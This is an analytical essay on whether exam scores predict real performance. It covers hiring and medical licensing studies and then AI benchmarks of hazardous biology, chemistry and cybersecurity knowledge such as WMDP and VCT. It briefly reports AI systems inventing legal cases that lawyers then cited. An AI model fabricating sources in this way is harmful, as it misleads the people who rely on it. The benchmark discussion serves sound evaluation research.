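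If everyone is trying hard, differences in performance should depend more on ability and knowledge. Klehe and Anderson tested this idea in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007). In their study, 138 student volunteers took a multiple-choice test of relevant knowledge, then spent an hour and a half looking up computer hardware prices on two retailers' websites. The task was deliberately tedious, and eight other volunteers gave up and left. Under maximum performance conditions, participants put in more effort than under typical conditions, differences in effort mattered less to the results, and knowledge and skill correlated more strongly with performance.

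How well cognitive ability tests predict job performance can depend heavily on how performance is measured. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, reanalysed studies that Hunter had collected. Cognitive ability had an average correlation of 0.49 with hands-on performance tests but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, and each average covers more than 3,000 people. Neither figure includes the disputed correction for range restriction, so the gap doesn't depend on it.

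Sackett and colleagues had already classed hands-on tests as measures of maximum performance and advised employers to choose deliberately whether to hire for maximum or typical performance. Both correlations can be right, since they describe different outcomes. A written test may predict fairly well whether a mechanic can repair an engine under observation, but less well how many engines the mechanic repairs properly in a year.

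Studies of maximum performance are therefore more relevant to whether a person could do a difficult job at all. Long projects complicate this because they also require persistence, which short tests hardly measure.

### Matching the test to the job

Knowledge tests differ in how well they predict job performance. Dye, Reck and McDaniel studied this in a 1993 meta-analysis, which QIC-WD's *Job Knowledge Tests* (2020) summarises for American child welfare employers. Tests predicted performance better when their content closely matched the knowledge the job required, and better in complex jobs than in simple ones. They also predicted success in training slightly better than later job performance. Schmidt and Hunter, citing the same meta-analysis, describe the advantage of tailored tests over commercial ones as slight. But a commercial test can also match a job well, as a machinist test does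 for a machining job.

The revised estimates for interviews also suggest that hiring methods predict performance better when their content is based on the job. Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. The questions in a structured interview usually come from a careful analysis of the job, though consistent questions and scoring probably account for part of the difference too.

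Personality questionnaires show the effect of matching a test to the job with less change to the test itself. According to SIOP, some versions add the words "at work" to each item or ask people to describe how they behave at work. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, these versions correlate with job performance at 0.23 for emotional stability, compared with 0.09 for general questionnaires. The correlation rises from 0.11 to 0.21 for extraversion and from 0.21 to 0.25 for conscientiousness. The studies behind these averages may differ in other ways, but both versions are questionnaires.

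Sackett and colleagues conclude that job-specific methods generally predict performance better than measures of general ability or personality. For cognitive ability, that conclusion depends partly on the disputed corrections. The evidence that knowledge tests predict performance better when they match the job more closely does not depend on those corrections, because it comes from comparing knowledge tests with one another.

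Which parts of a job a test covers seems to matter more than whether the test is written or practical. A bread bakery might learn more about an applicant from a written quiz on its own doughs and ovens than from a practical test in icing cakes.

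## Medical exams, demonstrated skill and patient outcomes

Most hiring studies compare a test with supervisors' ratings, which are an imperfect measure of good work. Medicine offers better evidence because researchers can compare knowledge, demonstrated skill and real outcomes within one profession. Many doctors sit a long written exam and a practical one before they can practise independently, and health systems then record what they prescribe, who complains about them and which of their patients die.

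### Miller's pyramid

The American medical educator George Miller proposed a four-level pyramid in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller held that no single method could assess all of medical practice and that each level needed its own methods. The table takes its definitions from *The ASK-SEAT*, a paper on assessing medical students, and the tests for each level from Essential GP Training Book's *Miller's Pyramid/Prism of Clinical Competence (1990)*.

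| Level | What the doctor does | Usual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Does | Works independently in everyday practice | Observation at work |
| Shows how | Performs in front of a patient | Simulations and staffed stations |
| Knows how | Applies knowledge, for example to plan treatment | Essays, case presentations, questions about a described patient |
| Knows | Recalls what the job requires | True/false and simple multiple-choice questions |

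In an exam with staffed stations, candidates move from room to room. Many rooms have a standardised patient, someone trained to present the same case in the same way to every candidate, and an examiner often marks the candidate against a checklist. In the terms used for hiring tests, each station is a small work sample, and everyday practice is the criterion. Exam-style questions belong to the two lower levels.

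Researchers have to track doctors in practice to learn how well a test at one level of the pyramid predicts performance at the top, because the pyramid doesn't show this.

### Exam scores and later practice

*Association between licensure examination scores and practice in primary care* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2002) followed 912 family doctors in Quebec through their first four to seven years of practice, during which they saw 3.4 million patients. The patients of doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on the licensing exam at the end of medical school had about 17 more breast screenings per 1,000 patients a year. These doctors also referred about three more patients per 1,000 to other doctors. Doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on drug knowledge prescribed drugs that were unsafe for the patient 12% less often, though the 95% confidence interval ran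 from a 23% reduction to no reduction. These relationships lasted throughout the study.

A larger study, *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007), covers complaints against 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec during their first two to twelve years of practice. Regulators upheld 696 complaints, or about three per 100 doctors a year. A doctor who scored two standard deviations lower than another on the written exam had a 39% higher rate of complaints, after adjustment for sex, specialty, province and country of training. That is a wide gap in scores, roughly the difference between a doctor who beats 16% of candidates and one who beats 84%. Specialty mattered more. Surgeons had more than twice the complaint rate of medical specialists, and the researchers suggest this may be because surgeons see more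 patients.

In one study, low exam scores also predicted that other doctors would judge a doctor's care to be unacceptable. Wenghofer, Klass and colleagues (2009), in *Doctor scores on national qualifying examinations predict quality of care*, studied 208 Ontario doctors whom the regulator had picked at random for an interview and a review of their patient records. The reviewers judged that 15 gave unacceptable care. Doctors in the bottom quarter on the written exam had 3.4 times the odds of that judgement, after adjustment for age, sex, training and specialty. The estimate is rough because so few doctors failed the review (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 10.2).

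If the bottom quarter contained 52 of the 208 doctors, an odds ratio of 3.4 means that about 15% of the low scorers gave unacceptable care, compared with about 5% of the others. Most low scorers therefore gave acceptable care, and about half of the doctors whose care was unacceptable had scored above the bottom quarter. A regulator could sensibly use the exam to decide whom to inspect first, but would often be wrong if it used the exam to decide who was unsafe.

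The Medical Council of Canada, which sets the exams, paid for a broader follow-up, *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2009), which compared exam scores with 12 outcomes. The overall written score predicted six of them. No score predicted whether doctors chose cost-effective drugs for high blood pressure. Among women, doctors with higher multiple-choice scores were less likely to prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics can't treat, but among men they were more likely to.

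Some such results will arise by chance when researchers make many comparisons. The follow-up includes 105 comparisons, counting each part of the exams separately, and 30 are statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about five. This is only a rough check because the scores overlap, but exams clearly predict something about practice.

### Patient deaths

The evidence on deaths comes mainly from the United States. In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues reported that, among doctors who had trained abroad and then taken the US licensing exam, those with lower scores had higher mortality among their patients a decade later. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, a study of British postgraduate exams, points out that Norcini's team implied a causal link without discussing causation directly. Researchers can't test for one by randomly assigning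 doctors to know more or less medicine.

Later American studies also link doctors' exam scores to patient survival. One, described in *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (Miller, 2024), looked at newly trained hospital doctors and the certification exam they take after specialist training. In another, researchers from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the US licensing exam, linked higher licensing scores to fewer deaths in hospital and shorter stays. In The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a commentary on medical education, the presenter spends nearly 45 minutes on objections to this finding.

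Any effect of exam knowledge on deaths is hard to isolate because most of what decides whether a patient lives has little to do with the doctor. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributes 5% of the variation in the risk of death among patients with five serious conditions to differences between doctors, and 12% to differences between hospitals. Even a test that perfectly measured everything about doctors that affects mortality could correlate with individual patients' outcomes at no more than about 0.22, the square root of 0.05. Also, if high-scoring doctors tend to get jobs at better hospitals, their patients will survive more often even if the doctors' knowledge makes no difference. Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for hospital characteristics, but only for the ones they have recorded.

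### What a practical exam adds

The same doctors took both the written and practical exams in the complaints study, so the two can be compared directly. The written exam had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 clinical problems, in which candidates made the critical decisions about a described patient. The practical exam had 20 cases.

| Score | Reliability | Change in complaint rate for a score two standard deviations lower |
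|---|---|---|
| Written exam, overall | 0.92 | +39% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.91 | +25% |
| Clinical decisions | 0.64 | +51% |
| Practical exam, overall | 0.77 | +19% |
| Communication | 0.41 | +38% |
| Taking a history and examining the patient | 0.66 | −2% |
| Problem-solving | 0.54 | +2% |

Overall, the written exam predicted complaints better than the practical exam did. The practical exam's predictive power came almost entirely from its communication score, and its other two parts had no detectable relationship with complaints. But the written exam hardly measured communication (the two scores correlated at 0.14), and the communication and clinical decisions scores together predicted complaints significantly better than the clinical decisions score alone.

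The practical exam added less to predictions of quality of care. Communication scores did not significantly improve the prediction of complaints about treatment. In Wenghofer and colleagues' study, doctors in the bottom quarter on the practical exam had 4.2 times the odds of an unacceptable review, but adding that exam to the written one did not significantly improve the prediction. Only 15 doctors had unacceptable reviews, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

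The clinical decisions score predicted complaints best, although that part of the exam was written. Its designers had chosen decisions that doctors often get wrong and that can harm patients when they do. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that this explains why the score predicted complaints so well, and recommend choosing practical cases in the same way. *The assessment of professional competence* (van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) similarly concludes from decades of medical testing that what a test measures depends more on the problem it poses than on whether candidates tick a box, write an answer or speak. This agrees with the evidence from hiring that a test's content matters more than its format.

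### Why a few cases are not enough

A practical exam with a few realistic cases looks more like the job than hundreds of questions do, but doctors who handle one case well often handle the next one badly, even within the same field. Van der Vleuten and colleagues call this content specificity and describe it as one of the best-documented findings in research on assessment. They estimate that a test needs at least three or four hours to be even minimally reliable, because luck in the choice of cases can strongly affect a short exam, however carefully the examiners mark it.

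The Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliability depends on length. If a test has reliability ρ, then a test k times as long, made of the same kind of material, should have a reliability of:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The Canadian communication score came from only three or four cases and had a reliability of 0.41. The formula gives a reliability of about 0.70 for 12 cases. Tamblyn and colleagues recommended 10 to 14 cases before using the score to pass or fail candidates, and the Medical Council increased the number of cases.

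The 450 multiple-choice questions had a reliability of 0.91. By the same formula, a test with 20 of them would have a reliability of about 0.31, far below the 0.77 of the 20 practical cases. Each practical case therefore gives much more information than a multiple-choice question. The written exam was more reliable because it had more than twenty times as many items.

Realistic tests can also lose their value when candidates learn how examiners mark them. Students at van der Vleuten and colleagues' medical school began memorising the marking checklists as soon as the school introduced staffed stations.

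### What doctors can do and what they do

A practical exam shows what a doctor can do, which may differ from what the doctor does on an ordinary working day. Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, compared the two in 34 Dutch family doctors. The doctors had agreed to let standardised patients visit their practices, but didn't know when they would come or with what complaints. Four visited each doctor, one each with headache, diarrhoea, shoulder pain and diabetes, and no doctor spotted any of them. Five months later the doctors saw the same four cases, played by different people, in a test with no time pressure and instructions to do their best.

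The patients counted the actions each doctor took, such as asking where the pain was. Doctors took 49% more actions in the test than in their practices. They completed 72% of the obligatory actions in the test but only 55% in their practices, so much of the substandard care came from doctors who knew how to do better.

More surprisingly, doctors who did more in the test did not tend to do more at work. The correlation between the two total scores was −0.04. With 34 doctors, the 95% interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.30, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Content specificity can't easily explain the result, because the doctors saw the same cases both times. But four cases are too few to show whether the result would hold for other cases.

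Rethans and colleagues divided each doctor's efficiency (the share of actions that were obligatory) by the length of the consultations, and found that this score had a correlation of 0.45 between the test and practice. They concluded that a test can predict practice if it accounts for efficiency and time. But efficiency alone hardly correlated between the two settings, while consultation length correlated at 0.49. The combined score may show little more than that doctors who are slow in the test are also slow in practice.

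Other Dutch researchers found a clearer relationship. For *Integrale toetsing* (2000), Ram, Rethans and colleagues recruited 100 family doctors, of whom 90 finished the study. The doctors took written tests at home, treated eight standardised patients in a simulated surgery, and filmed consultations with real patients in their own practices. Two groups did the simulation and the filming in opposite orders. After correction for unreliability, general medical knowledge correlated with the medical quality of the filmed consultations at 0.54 in one group and 0.43 in the other. For the simulated surgery, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.33.

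Knowledge alone accounted for 13% of the variation in the quality of the filmed consultations, and adding the simulation raised this to 19%. Ram and colleagues concluded that neither could replace watching doctors at work, but that written tests were the next best choice because they were much easier to run.

The cameras may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Ram's doctors knew they were on film, and 22% of one group and 36% of the other said this influenced them throughout. Their filmed work was therefore closer to maximum performance than the work seen by unannounced patients. Someone determined to cause harm will presumably try hard, so the gap between maximum and usual performance matters less for dangerous capabilities than it does in a busy surgery.

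### Knowledge without practice

Doctors' written scores do not always match their practical skill, even when they are doing their best. In *Performance-based assessment in continuing medical education for general practitioners*, Jansen, Scherpbier and colleagues (1996) gave 71 family doctors hands-on training in four skills, including resuscitation and inserting a tube into a vein. They randomly chose which two skills each doctor practised before a practical test and which two afterwards. The doctors also took a written test a month before the course and another at the end.

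Doctors who had not yet practised inserting the tube scored 50% on that part of the practical test, while those who had just had an hour's training scored 78%. Written scores on the same skill rose only from 76% before the course to 79% after it. The researchers thought their written questions were probably too easy. They wrote only six because they struggled to think of others that were meaningful. Across the four skills, correlations between written and practical scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.43. Short tests of single skills are unreliable, which weakens such correlations. Jansen and colleagues note that written and practical scores agree better when both cover a broad field.

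Although these doctors had an average of ten years' experience, an hour of practice changed their practical performance but had little effect on their written performance. The licensing studies can't show how much difference a complete lack of practice would make, because everyone in them had been through supervised clinical training. Canadian doctors took the practical exam after at least a year of postgraduate work with patients, and the complaints study counted their years in practice only from the end of their postgraduate training. The exams predicted which trained doctors would do better, but these studies didn't test whether exams predict the performance of people who have read the textbooks but never treated a patient.

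Correcting for range restriction doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the relationship between score and performance stays the same beyond the people studied. That may not hold for an AI model, which can get a high score by learning from text, without clinical training. Members of the public who ask it for medical advice usually have no clinical training either.

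## What exam-style tests of dangerous knowledge measure

A handful of exam-style question sets test what AI models know about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The best models now outscore human experts on most of them. Whether that is alarming depends on what the questions cover and how much the published scores leave out about the models' answers.

### The main question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. A harmless question in the same style would be "Which gas makes bread dough rise?", with oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and hydrogen as the options. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They started with the ways someone might develop a weapon, then avoided the most sensitive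 knowledge and covered material that leads up to it, borders on it or forms part of it. They also wanted to test "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a trained model.

The first version had 4,157 questions, and the current biology and chemistry sections have 1,273 and 408. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models from 2025 whose weights anyone can download scored 78% to 86% on biology, 65% to 77% on chemistry and 61% to 71% on cybersecurity.

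ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday biology research. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with a step changed or removed, describes the result, and asks for the correction. A baking version might give a recipe that mixes the yeast into water at 80°C, say that the dough never rose, and offer four possible changes. Meta's four models scored below human experts on ProtocolQA, though stronger models have reached or passed human level on several parts of LAB-Bench.

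The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which o3 outperformed 94% of experts, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, about two-thirds of which include an image.

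In the usual format, a VCT question describes a problem and lists four to ten statements, and the candidate must select every correct one. Here is a baking equivalent:

A baker's sourdough rose well all winter. In the summer heat the dough doubles in half the usual time, and the loaves spread flat in the oven. Which changes are likely to help?

- Shorten the rise.
- Use cooler water.
- Add more starter.
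- Let the dough rise somewhere warmer.
- Put the dough in the fridge for part of the rise.

The first, second and last are correct. A candidate who selects only two of them gets no marks.

SecureBio built two more tests in this format, without images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. A fourth test, World-Class Biology, has 96 free-response questions on very rare expert knowledge.

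The table compares typical experts with AI models from two sets of tests. Reflection, which makes the Beam model, tested 13 open-weight models for the *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

| Test | Typical expert | Best of 13 open-weight models | GPT-5.5 before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 21% without images, 22% with | 56% without images | 52% with images |
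| MBCT | about 33% | 59% | 56% |
| HPCT | about 31% | 61% | 65% |
| World-Class Biology | about 14% | 48% | 53% |

### Guessing and all-or-nothing marking

A model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, the lowest chemistry score in Meta's report, 64.6%, means the model knew about 53% of the answers. The true share is hard to determine, because a model with partial knowledge can rule out some options and guess among the others.

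VCT's all-or-nothing marking makes lucky guesses rare. Someone who accepts or rejects statements at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question right, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance with ten statements.

But this marking also gives low scores to candidates who judge most statements correctly. Suppose a virologist judges each statement correctly 80% of the time and a question has seven statements. If the judgements are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is 0.8^7, or 21%. At 90% per statement, it is 48%. The gap between experts at about 21% and models at about 50% could therefore come from a difference of only about ten percentage points on individual statements.

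Meta's report shows how much question format can affect scores. Meta and outside experts wrote a private set of questions about laboratory work on safer stand-ins for dangerous agents. On 200 questions with one correct answer, the four models tested scored 70% to 77%. On another 100 that could have several correct answers, they scored 29% to 42%, ranking in the same order. The two groups also contained different questions, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

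### Clues in the options

Multiple-choice options can also give the answer away. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions. Options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time.

The researchers tested gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, with each question's four options in all 24 possible orders. It answered 172 questions correctly in every order. They then deleted the questions and showed it only the options. It still chose correctly in every order for 39 of the 172, or 23%. The number rose to 72 when they counted those it got right in at least 20 of the 24 orders.

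A model can use knowledge to choose the right answer even when it can't see the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flawed questions, gives an example with four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer from the other three, which don't break down, that the question is about recycling, and choose the can on that basis. The toolkit therefore has the model guess the missing question, and reports a shortcut only if the model chooses the right option but guesses the wrong question.

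Clues such as answer length affect weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. A model that scores 86% on WMDP's biology questions knew about 81% of the answers if it guessed the rest at random. If it instead chose the longest option for the rest, and was right 42% of the time, it knew about 76%. But a model that had lost all its hazardous knowledge could still score 42% by choosing the longest option, which is a serious flaw in a test designed partly to check whether unlearning has worked.

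Some multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of these does not cause a flat loaf?", make no sense without their answer options. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used o3 to pick out the WMDP biology questions that would still work without them.

### Open answers and who marks them

Models do worse when they have to write the answer themselves. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor to LAB-Bench with more than 1,900 tasks, on which models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the matching parts of the original. In the new version of ProtocolQA, a model must name the error instead of choosing a correction. The researchers also used longer procedures and sometimes supplied them as documents, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the open format.

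Open questions may also change which model scores higher. On Meta's multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, the model Qwen3-Coder scored 51% and Meta's Code World Model 44%. On BioLP-Bench, where models must find the mistake in a procedure without answer options to choose from, Qwen3-Coder scored 12.5% and Code World Model 17.7%. The format may not explain the reversal, because the two tests also used different questions and the margins of error on the multiple-choice scores overlap.

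Evaluators often use another language model to grade open-ended answers. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used one at least partly. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a grader of this kind at RAND for biology answers, described in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

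For World-Class Biology, Reflection used a jury of three models, which compared each answer with an expert's explanation and marking guide and graded it by majority vote. If each juror is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. But language models learn from similar text, and if all three make the same mistakes, the jury is no more accurate than a single juror. All three jurors, one of them in a compressed version, were also among the 13 models being tested. A juror that favours answers like its own could therefore have raised its own score, though only if at least one other juror voted the same way.

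Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals. Reflection marked them as wrong on VCT, MBCT and HPCT. This gives a low score to a model that knows the answers but refuses to give them, which is misleading if a determined user can get around the refusals. SecureBio also reports scores that leave refusals out, but then each model is marked on different questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on HPCT by that measure, although Opus 4 had answered less than a tenth of the test.

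Even formatting can lower a model's score. Reflection's instructions used a dollar sign to show where the answer should go, and some models copied the sign into their answers. Reflection removed the sign before marking; otherwise, the marking software would have treated those answers as missing.

### Questions seen in training

A model may have been trained on a test's questions. WMDP's questions and answers have been public since 2024, so any later model's training data could include them. This is less likely for MBCT, HPCT and World-Class Biology, which SecureBio keeps private, according to its *2025 in Review*. In Bean and colleagues' review, 38.2% of benchmarks reused material from human exams or other existing sources, which increases the chance that models have trained on it.

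A correct answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't show whether a model has learned the subject or memorised the answer key. A model that has learned from a textbook that carbon dioxide makes dough rise could tell a user so, but one that has only seen that the answer to question 212 is C may not be able to use the fact anywhere else.

The distinction is harder to draw for VCT, because SecureBio credits the models' success to their training data. SecureBio suggests that the models combined scattered information from papers, online forums and patents, and so learned what virologists as a group would say. If so, the training data contains the information needed to answer the questions, and the test measures how well a model combines it.

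### Experts as a yardstick

The claim that a model beats experts depends on how the experts were tested. SecureBio gave each virologist questions in their own specialities, which should have raised their scores, and compared o3 with each virologist on the same questions. This matching also meant that some experts answered very few questions. On World-Class Biology, the only expert to beat GPT-5.5 had answered two.

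The experts also took the exam alone and in limited time, so their scores probably understate how well a working laboratory solves its problems. In the article on VCT, a SecureBio virologist recalls troubleshooting as a doctoral student by showing colleagues pictures of cells and pages from a notebook. Someone with a failed experiment can also think about the problem overnight or test a possible fix.

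The VCT's answer key may also contain errors. For each question, it records what a few virologists agreed on, yet individual virologists matched it only 22.1% of the time. All-or-nothing marking explains part of this low figure, but SecureBio also concludes that experts are worse than it expected at identifying the consensus of their own field. It also noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key. If the models are right in those cases, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists assessing AI that exceeds all human experts among the most pressing and neglected problems in the field.

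### How benchmark authors choose their questions

Bean and colleagues also examined how benchmark authors choose their questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189. A language model then screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the study's percentages depend on a fair amount of judgement.

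Almost every benchmark had a weakness. About a fifth did not define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions in the others were contested. Only 16% used margins of error or statistical tests to compare models. 12.3% consisted entirely of readily available material. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on such material with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

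Dangerous-knowledge tests use more deliberately chosen questions, but they intentionally omit the most dangerous part of the field. WMDP excludes sensitive and export-controlled information, and VCT also leaves out the most hazardous material. Evaluators therefore have to assume that a model which knows the surrounding material also knows the missing part or could work it out. This assumption is reasonable for a model that learned from the open internet, but weaker for one whose developer removed the most hazardous documents from the training data and kept the rest.

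### Which questions still separate the models

In June 2025, Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, but not VCT. SecureBio's tests still leave room for higher scores, although the leading models' scores are now close together. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61% on HPCT, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other.

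With 100 questions, differences this small mean little. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's HPCT score as 64.7%, plus or minus 0.2 points. A margin that narrow can only reflect how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again. Meta's HPCT margins, which also account for the choice of questions, are about eight points either way. Beam came first on HPCT and joint third on VCT, but eighth on both MBCT and World-Class Biology. Many of the gaps between neighbouring models were small enough to be due to chance.

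An overall score also hides which questions are doing the work. Item response theory, a method from human testing, estimates each candidate's ability together with two properties of each question. Difficulty is the level of ability at which a candidate has an even chance of answering correctly. Discrimination is how sharply the chance rises around that level. In a common version,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

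where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Take two questions with the same difficulty. If a is 0.5, a model one unit above that difficulty has a 62% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 38% chance. If a is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%, so the answer reveals far more about which model is better. A question far below every model's ability reveals almost nothing, whatever its discrimination.

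Benchmarks can contain many redundant questions. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks of safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. They could closely reproduce the models' standing on three broad traits with just 75 of the questions. Answer patterns can also help identify faulty questions. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses response patterns to flag suspect questions for experts to check.

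RAND applied the method to dual-use biology, which can be used for both good and harm. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a group of tasks still separates the strongest models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. This is more worrying than a rise in the average score alone, which can come from fewer mistakes on easy questions.

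However, the analysis can't confirm that these tasks matter. Item response theory identifies questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and a question about an obscure fact can do that just as well as one about a real obstacle. RAND's researchers used a separate classification of the tasks to judge their relevance.

The questions may also measure something broader than hazardous knowledge. Ai2, an American research institute, found a correlation of −0.89 between models' WMDP scores and their general reasoning ability. Ai2 scored WMDP for the absence of dangerous knowledge, so the negative sign means that models that reasoned better tended to answer more questions correctly. Correct answers may therefore mainly indicate that a model is generally capable. If so, its developer would learn little new from the test, though the model could still be harmful.

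### The case for troubleshooting questions

In a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench because of its content. VCT targets tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words, in areas relevant to making a pathogen. Many WMDP questions, in their opinion, read like a science quiz, and LAB-Bench uses published information about biology in general. They are particularly doubtful about ProtocolQA, because its errors are artificial and anyone following a published procedure would already have the correct version. LABBench2 partly addresses this by including some unpublished procedures, but experts still insert the errors.

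The research on doctors gives the argument some support. In the Canadian study, the best predictor of complaints was a set of written questions about decisions that doctors often get wrong. SecureBio says VCT's questions similarly cover the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance.

A test's resemblance to real problems is still evidence only about what the test covers. Ho and Berg offer no data that relate VCT scores to laboratory results, and they are sceptical of inferring from multiple-choice questions that a model would help an amateur. They regard low scores as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but high scores as ambiguous. The WMDP paper similarly says that a model might know the facts but be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

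VCT also covers only the tacit knowledge that its question writers managed to put into words. Written questions largely cannot test skill in handling equipment and living cells. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics somewhat overrate the importance of this skill, since virologists do not treat it as much more important than other obstacles. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, are more cautious and write that VCT results do not establish that a model can carry out experiments from start to finish.

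VCT also doesn't test whether a beginner could describe a problem as clearly as the experts who wrote its questions. SecureBio accepts that asking such questions takes some expertise, but argues that beginners can gain enough of it from tutorials, manuals and the models themselves. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices who had a model's help with written biology tasks, but they gave the novices ready-made questions, so their study didn't test this either.

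## Whether findings about people carry over to AI models

Part of the case for tests like VCT comes from research on people. Applying that research to AI models is an argument by analogy, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Among people, exam scores predict performance in practice.
2. They do so because the same ability and training produce both the score and the performance.
3. A model's exam score has a similar cause.
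4. Therefore, a model's exam score predicts its performance in practice.

The research on hiring and medicine supports the first premise, although the correlations are moderate. It gives some support to the second, because knowledge seems to help people do their jobs well, and most people in those studies had both studied and practised. The third premise is doubtful.

### Where a model's score comes from

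People in a job have usually learned the facts and practised the skills together, but a language model learns largely by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Much of that text is the product of human reasoning, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at reproducing the reasoning. It can learn real chemistry this way, but it can't physically practise laboratory work, so a high chemistry score doesn't indicate the practical experience it usually would in a person. Its training data may also include the exam's answers, which a human candidate rarely sees beforehand.

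A model's score can also depend on details that would hardly matter to a person. Kearns cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, substantially changed models' results. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which models did better when the correct answer was a common piece of text. Newer models may be less sensitive to these details.

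Exams written for people can also leave out skills that every qualified person has. Sühr and colleagues contrast the publicity about language models taking the American bar exam with a case in Wyoming, where a judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented. Examiners have little reason to test whether candidates invent cases, because qualified lawyers know not to, so a model can do well on the bar exam and still invent them.

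An exam score can also understate what a model can do, because performance on a long task depends heavily on the tools and instructions the model is given. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools for repairing real software faults. It repaired about 33% of them, while the best public system built on the same model repaired 62%, even though an exam taken by the model alone would give both the same score.

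### Whether the same score means the same thing

Part of the third premise can be tested. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people or models with the same underlying ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they are in. Without it, the same score can mean different things in the two groups.

Researchers often check this with a simple model of each question:

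X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on the question, ξ is the ability, and ε is random error. The loading, λ, is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and α is the baseline. Researchers estimate α and λ separately in each group and compare them. If λ differs, the score depends more strongly on the ability in one group than in the other. If only α differs, one group scores higher at the same level of ability. For example, if models gained ten points on a virology exam because they saw similar questions in training, a model that beat an expert by ten points would be no better at virology than the expert.

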